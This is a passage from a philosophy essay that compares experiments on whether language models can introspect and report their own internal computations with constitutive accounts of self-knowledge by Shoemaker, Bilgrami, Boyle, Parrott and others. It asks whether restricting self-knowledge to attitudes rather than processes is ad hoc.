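For the second kind of question, the researchers replaced some of the target's activations with those from a different input. For example, the target might complete "Paris is the capital of" with some activations taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change and, if so, to what. For the third kind, the researchers removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change.

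| What the explainer had to state | Target | Copy of the target, trained | Different model, trained | Copy of the target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates a feature (score out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of replacing activations (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

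Training made a large difference on all three tasks. A copy of the target also did better than the different model each time, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. It learned faster too. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower. Size didn't make up for being a different model. Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly nine times as large, scored at most 74.1 when it described the smaller model's features.

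But the first task doesn't require a model to find anything within itself. Li and colleagues took the feature from the target and inserted it into the explainer's input as an extra token. A copy of the target can read this token easily because its own activations have the same format, whereas a different model first has to learn to convert it. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B a head start on the conversion, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1. Two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1, about the same as the target's own copy. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which a close relative can also have. A model explaining its own addition would also have to pick out the relevant features itself.

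The copy's lead was largest on the third task, which involves no inserted feature, but the copy could have another advantage there. A model can predict what it would answer without the hint by, in effect, trying the question without it, much as you might predict your order at a restaurant by imagining the menu. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this point about an earlier experiment in which models learned to predict their own behaviour. A model that simulates itself has an advantage over outsiders, but it may learn only what it would answer, not how it reaches the answer.

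Other researchers have not always found a self-advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes similar training, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour or the other model's. Training improved their judgements substantially, but each model became as good at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself.

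Training changes the explainer while the target stays fixed, so a trained copy is describing an earlier version of itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that, after training on explanations of a fixed target, a model described its own changed behaviour better than it described the target's, although no one had trained it on the changes. If the model had only memorised facts about the target, we would expect it to describe the target better.

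Some methods reward faithful explanations instead of supplying examples to copy. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah and Siegel (2026) used rewards to train models to mention the factors that had affected their decisions. On their measure, scores rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and up to 0.691 on kinds of task left out of the training. But transfer to new tasks depended on the model and the set-up, for reasons they can't yet explain. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that reward-based training helps models generalise what they have learned about themselves, including how confident they were in an answer.

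None of this work trained a model to explain how it adds, but the method would be much the same. Researchers could trace many sums, write down what the traces show, and train the model to give those descriptions. If it then correctly described sums that it did in an unusual way, that would be good evidence that its explanations had come to depend on how it adds. If it described every sum as an estimate plus a lookup, it might only have learned to recite a new explanation in place of the old one.

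### Information that never reaches the words

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models can tell that anything has happened inside them. Ferrara gave eight models ordinary benchmark questions, altered their activations partway through, and asked them whether their computation had changed. In "sham" runs, Ferrara asked the same questions but altered nothing. The sham runs matter because a model that always says "yes" would be right about every alteration without having noticed any of them.

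Mistral-7B nearly did this, reporting a change in 95% of altered runs but also in 90% of sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B almost always said that nothing had changed. Ferrara scored the reports by the probability that an altered run gets a stronger report of change than a sham run, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5. Together, these two models scored 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of runs. The result was also at chance in a smaller set of tests on all eight models.

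Ferrara then trained probes to detect the alterations from the same two models' activations. At the altered layer, the probes were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. At later layers they made no errors on the 48 test examples. So information about the alterations was still in the activations shortly before the models produced their answers.

As with the probes for carries, this doesn't show that the models could use the information. But Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, using 400 examples of altered runs and 400 of sham runs. In a test on 100 new alterations and 100 sham runs, it was right every time. The untrained version had the information but didn't report it, and a modest amount of training changed that.

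Even before this training, Qwen's reports contained some information about whether a run had been altered. Each model had to answer yes or no and state how confident it was. Qwen answered "no" whether or not there had been an alteration, but its average confidence was 0.86 in the sham runs and 0.62 in the altered runs. Confidence distinguished the two kinds of run with a score of 0.647, which is better than chance but well short of reliable.

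The parallel with the sum is imperfect because Ferrara imposed the changes from outside. Ferrara acknowledges that the results support conclusions about ordinary computation only indirectly. A model might fail to detect artificial disturbances but still be able to report something about how it adds, or the reverse. The models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the strongest models can do. Still, the results fit Anthropic's account well. If self-reports depend on what training has taught a model to say, its activations can contain information that its reports leave out.

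### Does the model have to represent its own states?

Singh and colleagues think the evidence for introspection in language models is weaker than it looks. They set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, by which they mean that a report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The other is "second-order" computation, which means the model must represent something about its own representations, such as that it produced an answer by guessing.

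Some experiments that seemed to show introspection don't meet even the condition of privileged access. In one, researchers sorted sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that she is loved, into two groups according to the activations the sentences produced in a model. The model then learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers using only the model's initial representations of the words did at least as well. When they made the groups arbitrary, so that a sentence's meaning no longer gave a clue, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

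Singh and colleagues also examined concept injection, in which researchers add the representation of a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the change. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had distinguished injections from normal runs, often reported an injection in this condition too. They couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart even when "textual manipulation" was one of the options. They may have been responding to anything unusual, whether it was in the activations or the prompt.

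The condition of second-order computation is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be highly reliable without representing the activations as its own or as anything else. They also point out that a model relies on its hidden states when it classifies a film review as positive, though this isn't considered introspection.

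Ferrara's trained model could be using such a rule. The test alterations all replaced activations at the same layer and the first three tokens, so they may have left a simple trace that the model learned to recognise. Such a rule could also produce the model's perfect score. Ferrara used the model mainly to show that the tests would detect accurate reports if there were any, and doesn't present it as proof of introspection.

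The objection's force depends on what a detection account requires. Singh and colleagues aim it at the view that a model inspects its own states, and they mention Armstrong's inner sense as one version. If detection requires a state that represents another state, these training experiments don't show detection. But the petrol gauge works because its needle moves with the level in the tank, even though it doesn't represent petrol in any such rich sense. If detection requires only that one state vary with another, Ferrara's trained model detects the alterations, at least those of the kind it was trained on.

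### Adding a gauge

A model's ability to report its own processes seems to be independent of whether those processes work. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but could not say how. Ferrara could alter Qwen2.5-7B's activations whether or not the model had learned to report this, so training added a report of something that was already happening. Before training, Qwen's stated confidence tracked these alterations only weakly, and its yes-or-no answers stayed the same whether or not its activations had been altered.

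We would expect this on a detection account of process reports, since training may be able to create or improve a causal link between a process and a report. Constitutive theorists who accept the attitude restriction can accept all of this too. So the experiments don't show which of the two accounts is right about how we know our attitudes, even if detection is the right account of how a model could come to know how it adds.

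Suppose that further training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to say, correctly, that it had combined a rough estimate with a remembered last digit. It would have new knowledge about itself, but it would add as before and still answer 95. A constitutive theorist has to explain why a rational thinker couldn't similarly have a complete belief that the answer is 95 and only later come to know that it has that belief.

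## What constitutive accounts of self-knowledge claim

Constitutive accounts hold that, for a rational thinker, having a belief already involves knowing about it. On this view, the knowledge can't be added later, unlike the reports that Ferrara trained a model to give.

### Self-intimation and authority

Let S be any thinker, and write B(p) for "S believes that p" and B(B(p)) for "S believes that S believes that p". For belief, the constitutive thesis has two directions:

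Self-intimation: if S is rational, S has the concept of belief, and B(p), then B(B(p)).

Authority: if B(B(p)), then B(p).

Self-intimation implies that if Nadia believes the shop is shut, she believes that she believes it. Authority implies that if she believes that she believes it, she does believe it. A belief she was unaware of would be a counterexample to self-intimation, and a false belief about what she believes would be a counterexample to authority.

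The concept condition excludes thinkers who can't have second-order beliefs. A dog may believe there is food in its bowl, but without a concept of belief it can't believe that it believes this. Authority doesn't need the condition, because its "if" clause already describes someone who has the concept. The rationality condition is modest. Sydney Shoemaker, the best-known defender of a constitutive account, asks only for "normal intelligence, rationality, and conceptual capacity" (quoted in Byrne and Paul 2015, *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, an MIT seminar handout). People who meet this standard make mistakes, but they can usually see what follows from what, and they change their minds when the evidence is against them.

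B(B(p)) must also be a belief that S would express with the word "I". If Nadia lost her memory, she might read in a diary that someone called Nadia thinks the shop is shut, without realising that she is Nadia. She would then have a belief about what she herself believes, but not the kind the thesis concerns. The belief's source also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, but he is mistaken, so she is wrong about her own attitude. A defender of authority can reply that authority covers only what people believe about themselves in the first-person way, not what they believe on a therapist's word.

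A perfect inner detector would also make the two conditionals true, so their truth isn't enough for a constitutive account. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, therefore defines constitutive accounts as holding that part of what it is to believe that p is to believe that one believes it, or the other way round, much as part of what it is to be scarlet is to be red. This would make the connection between the two beliefs necessary, whereas on a detection account it is contingent, however reliable the detector.

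### The self-blind man

In *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II*, first published in 1994, Shoemaker (1996) rejects two views of the mind. On the view he calls Cartesian, every mental state reveals itself to the person who has it. On the opposite view, mental states are as independent of our knowing about them as trees are of our seeing them. He argues against the second view by trying to imagine a man for whom it would be true.

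In a 1988 paper, Shoemaker introduced George, a man who is as intelligent, rational and conceptually able as anyone else but is self-blind. George has no first-person access to his beliefs at all. He can wonder whether he believes that it is raining, but to find out he has to watch what he does or study his own brain. This is more than an ordinary lapse, such as a soldier not noticing a wound until the battle is over.

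If a detection account is right, George should be possible, because losing an inner detector, like going blind, should remove a source of information and leave a person's intelligence intact. Shoemaker argues that George is impossible because self-blindness would have three consequences that are inconsistent with being rational.

If George were self-blind about his beliefs, he would make judgments such as "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. The sentence could be true, since the rain doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but it is absurd to assert it. George might reach this judgment if the sky indicated rain while his own behaviour suggested that he didn't believe it was raining. He would also be unable to tell other people what he believes, so cooperating with them would be hard. And he would know his own mind only in the way he knows other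 people's. If he were self-blind about pain as well, he might watch himself take an aspirin without realising that he was in pain.

But a rational man would avoid all this. George understands what belief is, so he can see that it is improper to affirm something and deny that he believes it. He also knows that he should answer "Do you believe that it's raining?" in the same way as "Is it raining?" Since it often helps to let others know what he is assuming, he will sometimes volunteer "I believe that it's raining". Nothing he says or does distinguishes him from a person with ordinary self-knowledge. Shoemaker thinks that either we can't be sure that the rest of us aren't self-blind too, or George was never self-blind, because his rationality and his concept of belief had already given him self-knowledge. Shoemaker prefers the second explanation.

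Shoemaker considers the objection that all George's evidence about the weather might support rain while all the evidence of his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it's raining. George would then be torn between the evidence and the rule against Moore-paradoxical sentences, and his puzzlement would reveal that he lacks ordinary self-knowledge. Shoemaker replies that this is impossible, because the evidence about what George believes should include his evidence about the weather. If that clearly points to rain, the rest can't clearly show that he doesn't believe it's raining.

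Byrne and Paul think this reply begs the question. Suppose the cat has come in soaking wet, rain is forecast, and George is going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. To count the wet cat as part of his own evidence, George has to know that he believes the cat is wet. But George is self-blind, so Shoemaker can't assume he knows this.

They also ask why George hasn't just found a way to fake self-knowledge. Shoemaker is tempted to say that if everything is as if a creature knows its beliefs, then it does know them. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a handout from the same seminar, questions this inference because people can confabulate and because we usually defer to what others say about themselves. The worry is more pressing for language models. A model trained on human text will seldom write "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", because people seldom write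 it, so the omission is very little evidence that the model knows what it believes.

Shoemaker also argues that rational people must know what they believe, because they revise their beliefs to keep them consistent. This argument doesn't depend on how George talks. One objection is that the revision might happen automatically. MIT's handout replies on Shoemaker's behalf that some of the things people do to resolve a conflict make sense only if they know about it. Suppose Nadia believes that the shop is shut and also that it never shuts before six, and it is now five. She may go back to read the sign on the door, and knowing that her beliefs conflict would give her a reason to. But she might also go back because she is wondering when the shop shuts, which is a question about the shop rather than about her beliefs.

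### What the second-order belief consists of

Shoemaker says that ordinary people "obviously" don't regularly reason as George does about when to say "I believe". He concludes from the example that first-order beliefs, together with normal intelligence, rationality and concepts, are enough to explain all the behaviour that we treat as evidence of second-order beliefs. He then uses functionalism to argue that having second-order beliefs requires nothing more.

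Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes. For example, believing that there is lemonade in the refrigerator partly consists in being disposed to go there when one wants lemonade, and to be surprised if there is none. Something physical has to play this role, presumably a brain state in people, and Shoemaker calls it the "core realization" of the belief. It can play the role only in the right surroundings, just as a brain state can register red things only while it is connected to working eyes. The core together with these surrounding facts is the "total realization".

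Shoemaker finds it plausible, according to the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004), that a belief and the belief that one has it share the same core. The total realization of the second-order belief is larger, and includes that of the first-order belief as a part. (He also suggests that two states might have different cores and overlapping total realizations, but the guide finds it hard to see how such an overlap could hold necessarily.)

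Suppose a brain state X is the core of Nadia's belief that the shop is shut. X leads her to walk on to the next shop and tell a friend not to bother coming. Because she is rational and has the concept of belief, X also leads her to answer "yes" when the friend asks whether she really believes the shop is shut, and to reconsider if she learns something that conflicts with that belief. We would expect all this of someone who believes that she believes the shop is shut. Functionalists hold that a state that plays the role of a second-order belief is one, so on their view Nadia has the second-order belief without forming a new core state.

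This explanation is about causes, but it doesn't give Nadia knowledge of them. The way X works lets her know what she believes, even if she has never heard of X.

Shoemaker later made the stronger claim that the second-order belief contains the first-order belief and can't exist without it. This means authority has no exceptions. On his view, when people seem to be wrong in thinking that they believe something, they have two contradictory beliefs. For example, a manager might sincerely say that men and women do the job equally well but always hire men. Shoemaker would say that the manager believes in equality and also believes the opposite, and that he is mistaken about which belief is dominant.

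In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), Shoemaker limits self-intimation to "available" beliefs, which a person is ready to assent to, use as premises and act on. The manager's belief that men are better may not be available in this sense, so he can have it without knowing it, and even believe that he doesn't have it.

Shoemaker denies that a rational person could be self-blind about pains, perceptual experiences, desires or what they are trying to do, as well as about beliefs. We would have to say of a man who was self-blind about pain that "his pains hurt, but they don't hurt him", which Shoemaker calls nonsense. The guide distinguishes perceptual experience, which is how things look to someone, from states that merely register information about the surroundings. A person can, and presumably often does, have such states without having access to the information, as with the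 early processing in Nadia's visual system.

### Beliefs as commitments

Bilgrami's *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010) begins with versions of self-intimation (which he calls transparency) and authority for beliefs and desires, then qualifies both. He thinks words like "belief" and "desire" are ambiguous. A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition, or the thought that one ought to smoke, which is a commitment. A belief can likewise be a tendency to behave in certain ways or a commitment. Someone who believes there is a table in front of her is committed to believing there is something in front of her, whether or not she draws that conclusion.

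If someone never acts on a supposed disposition, even in suitable conditions, we doubt that she has it. But people often fail to live up to their commitments and still have them, as long as they are prepared to accept criticism and try to do better. Bilgrami argues that commitments are self-intimating because nobody can try to live up to something they don't know they have.

One objection to Bilgrami is that people have commitments they don't know about. Calvin Normore, writing in the same symposium, says that he has commitments to his family that he never undertook, and that he is committed to logical consequences he hasn't noticed. The point about logic is a weaker objection than it seems, because Bilgrami distinguishes a belief from the further things it commits one to believing. But the family commitments suggest that a person can be bound by something without being aware of it, so Bilgrami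 needs to explain why belief is different.

For Bilgrami, dispositions are self-intimating only if they are connected with actions for which others could justifiably blame or resent the person. He builds on P. F. Strawson's idea that to resent an action is to treat it as free, and adds that resentment is justified only if the person knew about the beliefs and desires behind the action. One reviewer objected that when a self-deceived person harms someone out of spite, we blame her for the spite as well. Bilgrami answers that we do, but without justification. This is hard to accept, because it means that the better people hide their spite from themselves, the less justified we are in resenting it.

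On Bilgrami's account, authority holds only for commitments. Suppose a woman believes that she believes her health is fine, but her friends can see that she is full of anxiety about it. Bilgrami says her second-order belief is true, though it would be simpler to call it false. She does believe, as a commitment, that she is healthy, but she also believes, without being aware of it, that she is ill. She still has the commitment even though her behaviour shows that she isn't living up to it.

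He argues that if the woman says "I believe that I'm healthy" insincerely, she has no such second-order belief, so there is nothing for authority to apply to. If she says it sincerely, she must be ready to accept criticism for her anxious behaviour once she notices it, and to try to change. Anyone ready to do that has the commitment, so he concludes that anyone who has the second-order belief also has the belief it is about.

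The weak point is the claim that sincerity requires this readiness. Kate is sincere when she repeats her therapist's opinion that she distrusts her mother. If someone pointed out that she still tells her mother everything, she might well conclude that the therapist was wrong and feel no need to trust her mother less. Bilgrami would have to say either that she was insincere or that his account doesn't cover beliefs that come from a therapist.

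Annalisa Coliva also restricts her thesis to commitments, but reverses the direction of dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that taking oneself to believe something can constitute believing it. The encyclopedia compares this with Victoria McGeer's view that describing our own attitudes commits us to acting to match the description. Someone who says "I want to go to the beach" has a reason to go when the chance comes, and going helps make her words true. This gives authority a natural explanation, but it works only for things a person can still bring about, which excludes past steps in a calculation, such as having carried the 1.

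### Awareness without a second belief

Matthew Boyle denies that believing something and believing that one believes it are two different conditions. Parrott takes him to mean that they are the same state conceived in two ways. The formula B(B(p)) doesn't fit Boyle's later view very well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, because the awareness he describes is not a further belief about a belief. To deliberate about whether the shop is shut, Nadia has to be aware, at least tacitly, of whether she is treating the matter as settled or as a hypothesis to investigate. If she is treating it as settled, this awareness is part of her belief, even though her attention is on the shop.

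Boyle's claim covers conscious beliefs. It may be easier to accept than Shoemaker's, since it doesn't imply that people have an extra belief for each of their beliefs. But it is also further from ordinary self-knowledge, which people can put into words. Boyle allows that this more explicit self-knowledge takes reflection.

### Close relatives: Burge and Moran

Tyler Burge and Richard Moran also connect self-knowledge with rationality, but their main claims are about what justifies self-knowledge. Burge holds that we are responsible for keeping our beliefs consistent and in line with the evidence, and that we can't do this without judgments about which beliefs we have. He concludes that we are entitled to rely on those judgments. Moran argues that rational thought depends on a right to assume that our reasons shape our attitudes. This right also entitles us to answer "Do you believe that there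 will be a third world war?" by thinking about the likelihood of war, without looking inward.

Both arguments allow a belief and the knowledge of it to be separate states. We could be entitled to rely on our judgments about our beliefs even if the connection between the two were causal. For this reason, Bilgrami objects to describing self-knowledge in terms of entitlement. He thinks entitlement belongs with perception, where something in the world gives us a reason to form a new belief about it. On his account, we don't move from having a belief to forming a second belief about it.

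Burge comes closest to discussing mechanisms. In a passage that Parrott quotes, he says that much of our reasoning is "blind, poorly accessible, and unaware", so he doesn't think that rational thinkers know all the processes behind their beliefs. Moran's view is harder to classify, because the assumption that reasons shape our attitudes is partly about where the attitudes come from.

| Philosopher | The connection | What it covers | What it leaves out | Causes and processes |
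|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker | A belief, given rationality and concepts, makes up the second-order belief | Available beliefs; also desires, pains, perceptual experiences and what one is trying to do | Beliefs that are not available | Explain the connection, but the thinker need not know them |
| Bilgrami | Having a commitment requires knowing of it, and a sincere second-order belief requires the commitment | Beliefs and desires as commitments; self-intimation also covers dispositions behind accountable actions | Other dispositions; authority covers no dispositions | Dispositions are causal tendencies, so authority doesn't extend to them |
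| Coliva | Taking oneself to have a belief can constitute having it | Beliefs and desires as commitments | Attitudes that are not commitments | Scope depends on the kind of attitude, not on its causes |
| Boyle | Awareness is built into believing | Conscious beliefs | Beliefs that are not conscious | The awareness is of how one is treating a question, such as whether it is settled |
| Burge | Responsibility for beliefs gives an entitlement to judgments about them | Beliefs and other attitudes that we must know about to meet rational norms | Sensations such as itches | Much reasoning is "blind" |
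| Moran | The right to assume that reasons shape attitudes makes self-knowledge possible | Attitudes that answer to reasons, such as beliefs and intentions | Sensations such as itches | Concerned with reasons rather than mechanisms |

None of these philosophers claims that a rational thinker must know the mechanism that produced a belief. This leaves open whether they have a principled reason for not requiring such knowledge, and whether the agency that Burge and Moran emphasise requires people to know their reasons.

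### Does constitution follow?

Several critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that nobody could be both rational and self-blind, but deny that this supports a constitutive account. Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George may be bound to know what he believes, but he needn't know it by introspection, because a self-blind man has other evidence about himself. Kind argues that this evidence is enough to explain what Shoemaker says about Moore's paradox. If rationality guarantees only that we know our beliefs, and not how we know them, the rest of us might still use an inner sense.

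A defender of inner sense could say that a creature without it would not be rational. Shoemaker can answer that this makes inner sense very unlike the other senses, since blind people are no less rational than anyone else. But this reply shows only that sight is a poor comparison, because a mechanism could be essential to rationality and still work by detecting independent states.

Parrott explains why self-blindness might be impossible even if beliefs and second-order beliefs are separate. Two properties can be independent even though a certain kind of thing can't have one without the other. For example, a sack of flour can be heavy without being made of metal. An iron anvil can't, but only because it can't exist without being made of metal. Similarly, rational thinkers might be unable to have beliefs without first-person access to them because of what it is to be rational, not because of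 what it is to believe. Shoemaker's comparison with trees and mountains hides this possibility, because trees are things in their own right, whereas beliefs are properties of thinkers.

Parrott then explains why rationality requires this access. Suppose he notices that he keeps checking his locks and looking over his shoulder, and infers that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. His behaviour is good evidence that he has this belief, but no evidence that the neighbourhood is unsafe. If he learned about all his beliefs this way, he would have to leave open, for each one, that he might have no good reason for it. But rational people take their beliefs to depend on reasons, and stop believing something when they judge that there are none. (They needn't know what the reasons are, since they may have forgotten them.) So they must have a way of knowing their beliefs that doesn't rely on watching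 themselves. Parrott argues that this requires only that a rational person be disposed to form true beliefs about her attitudes.

The University of Notre Dame guide raises a similar worry about the condition that George has the concept of belief. Necessarily, a human who is short-lived by our standards dies before 120, but this follows from the meaning of "short-lived" and tells us nothing about what it is to be human. Similarly, perhaps nobody counts as having the concept of belief unless they have first-person access to their own beliefs. Self-blindness would then be impossible because of what it takes to have the concept, not because of the nature of belief.

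These objections weaken the argument from George, but they don't refute Shoemaker's functionalist explanation. If any state that plays the role of a second-order belief is one, and Nadia's belief that the shop is shut already plays that role, then she has the second-order belief whatever we conclude about George. But the explanation has to be defended without the argument from George, and a critic can accept functionalism and still think that believing that one believes something has its own role, played by a separate state.

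Parrott also keeps the two beliefs separate because people are sometimes ignorant or mistaken about what they believe. In one of his examples, someone believes that degrees from his own university are far superior to others, but would not discover this even if he thought about it carefully. Shoemaker can reply that the belief isn't available, and Bilgrami that it is a disposition and not a commitment. Parrott accepts that such replies are possible but finds them needlessly complicated. If the two beliefs are separate, some mistakes are simple to explain, because tiredness or distraction can stop a person from forming the second-order belief that she is disposed to form.

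On Parrott's view, Nadia could believe that the shop is shut and only later come to believe that she believes it, although she couldn't go through her whole life like that. On Shoemaker's view, if her belief is available, she already has the second-order belief. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because for Shoemaker, having the second-order belief shows largely in a readiness to say "I believe that it's shut" and to act accordingly, and Parrott agrees that a rational person normally has that readiness. They disagree about whether this readiness is already a belief.

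## Whether limiting the thesis to attitudes is ad hoc

Shoemaker and Parrott disagree about whether Nadia's readiness to say "I believe that it's shut" is already a second belief. But neither thinks she must know how her visual system told a dark window from a bright one. A critic can ask whether constitutive theorists have any reason to exclude such processes from their thesis, other than that people, and now a language model, describe them badly.

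### What makes a restriction ad hoc

A hypothesis is ad hoc if its only purpose is to save a theory from the evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) quotes Karl Popper's complaint about those who rescue a refuted theory by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption" or by reinterpreting the theory so that it escapes refutation. The attitude restriction looks like such a reinterpretation, since it takes "knowing one's own mind" in a sense that keeps the misreported sum from counting against the theory.

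But wanting to save a theory isn't always a fault. In 1845 and 1846, Adams and Le Verrier each proposed an unseen planet to explain why Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. They were trying to save the theory, yet Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, finds no sign that astronomers of the time thought the proposal ad hoc, even before anyone had seen Neptune.

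Philosophers have therefore looked for a fault in the hypothesis itself. Popper suggested that an ad hoc hypothesis makes a theory harder to refute. A more popular suggestion is that it lacks independent support, meaning that the only evidence for it is the evidence it was meant to explain away. Schindler argues that neither works as a definition. When experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, Lorentz and FitzGerald proposed that moving bodies contract by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein called this ad hoc, although it made a new, testable prediction, which turned out to be false. Schindler prefers an account based on coherence.

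These suggestions are still useful as warning signs. We should distrust the attitude restriction if its only purpose is to escape a counterexample, nothing else supports it, and it leaves little that could refute the thesis.

The constitutive thesis rests on philosophical argument rather than experiment, so mathematics offers a closer comparison. Imre Lakatos, who worked in Popper's department in London, wrote a dialogue, *Proofs and Refutations*, about a conjecture concerning polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then

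V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, so V − E + F = 4. In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil called Delta calls this solid a "monster" and denies that it is a polyhedron. As further counterexamples appear, Delta keeps changing the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude them. Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. No counterexample would then be possible, but the theorem would be uninformative.

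A better way to restrict the conjecture is to use its proof. The proof in the dialogue begins by removing a face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as if it were made of rubber. This can't be done with the hollow cube, so we can make it a condition of the theorem that the surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Currie describes the general pattern, in which the premises of the proof become the conditions of the theorem. The new condition excludes the hollow cube, as Delta's definitions did, but it also explains why the cube is an exception.

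The attitude restriction is principled, then, if the argument for the constitutive thesis works for attitudes and breaks down for processes.

### Why the dates don't settle it

Shoemaker published his main papers on self-blindness in 1988 and 1994, about three decades before Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its addition, so the restriction to attitudes can't have been a response to the model. But psychologists already had similar evidence about people by 1977, when Nisbett and Wilson reported that people often misidentify what influenced their choices. Shoemaker could have known of such results and limited his thesis to attitudes to avoid them.

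He did set the limit early, since his 1994 lecture opens by setting aside the idea that mental entities "of whatever kind" reveal themselves to the person who has them. This shows that he never claimed that self-knowledge is complete, but it doesn't show that he had a good reason for putting the limit there. Timing doesn't settle whether a limit is arbitrary, because even one added after a counterexample can follow from the proof, as it does for polyhedra.

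### A thinker who can't tell how she thinks

Shoemaker argued that George, a rational man who could learn about his own beliefs only as an outsider would, is impossible. We can test whether the argument extends to processes by imagining Ruth, who is as intelligent and rational as anyone else and knows what she believes in the ordinary way. But she can find out how she reached a belief only as an outsider would, for example by studying her mistakes or a scan of her brain. If Shoemaker's reasons for thinking George impossible apply equally to Ruth, constitutive theorists have no good reason to leave processes out of their thesis.

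A remark like "36+59 is 95, but I don't believe it" would give George away, if anything did. Shoemaker argues that George would avoid such remarks, because a rational man can see that they are absurd. Asserting the first half expresses the belief that the second half denies. Ruth could say "36+59 is 95, but I did not carry a one" without absurdity, for example if she had counted on her fingers or remembered the answer. Even "36+59 is 95, but I have no idea how I got that" would be surprising but not absurd.

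Shoemaker's point about questions doesn't extend to processes either. Anyone who understands what belief is can see that they should answer "Do you believe that it's 95?" in the same way as "Is it 95?" But someone can understand what carrying is without thinking that "Did you carry a one?" must get the same answer as "Is it 95?"

One remark about a process does come close to paradox: "36+59 is 95, but I worked it out by a method that usually gives the wrong answer." Unless Ruth has other evidence for 95, she shouldn't be so confident. But she can avoid this conflict without knowing what her method was, as long as she doesn't rely on its result while thinking it unreliable. Rationality requires any opinions she has about her method to fit her confidence in the answer, but it doesn't require them to be true.

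Shoemaker also argued that self-blindness would make cooperation hard. Winokur's *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* (2022) quotes his explanation that telling people what we believe and intend helps them predict what we will do and correct our mistakes. If we had to work out our own beliefs from our behaviour, other people might as well work them out for themselves. Suppose Ruth and a friend are buying two tins of paint, for £36 and £59. It helps the friend to know that Ruth thinks the total is £95, because that is how much she will bring, but he can make his plans without knowing whether she carried a one.

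George would also be a stranger to himself. According to Parrott, this is a problem because evidence about our behaviour can show that we believe something without giving us any reason to think it true. If a scan shows Ruth that she estimated the total and looked up the last digit, she learns about herself as a stranger would. But she already knows that she believes the answer is 95, and she can check it by thinking about the numbers, without having to decide whether to endorse her circuitry.

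Some discoveries about processes are more disturbing. Suppose Ruth learns that a job applicant's accent is the only reason she thinks he is dull. She may well feel like a stranger to herself, and she should reconsider her opinion. But before she learned this, she lacked evidence against one of her beliefs, which can happen to any rational person. George's problem was much worse, because he had no ordinary way of knowing that he held any belief.

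Shoemaker's functionalist explanation has the same limit, and it doesn't depend on George. The state that makes Ruth rely on 95 also makes her say "yes" when someone asks whether she believes it, given that she is rational and has the concept of belief. But she can be rational, understand what estimating is, and have a process that estimates totals without being at all inclined to say "I estimated".

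So the limit comes from the argument for the thesis, much as the condition on polyhedra comes from the proof. The argument may still be unsound. Byrne and Paul, Kind, and Parrott all think that Shoemaker's case against self-blindness fails to establish a constitutive account. If they are right, the thesis and its limit both lose this support. A critic can reject both, but can't accept the argument and still call the limit arbitrary.

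### Checking, teaching and correcting

The comparison with George is less clear when people need to find a mistake. If a pupil says that 36 and 59 make 85, her teacher will want to know whether she forgot to carry or misread a number. The lesson will go faster if the pupil can say which. Ruth has a similar problem if she adds the numbers twice and gets 95, then 85. She can see that the answers conflict, but to find out where she went wrong, she needs to know what she did.

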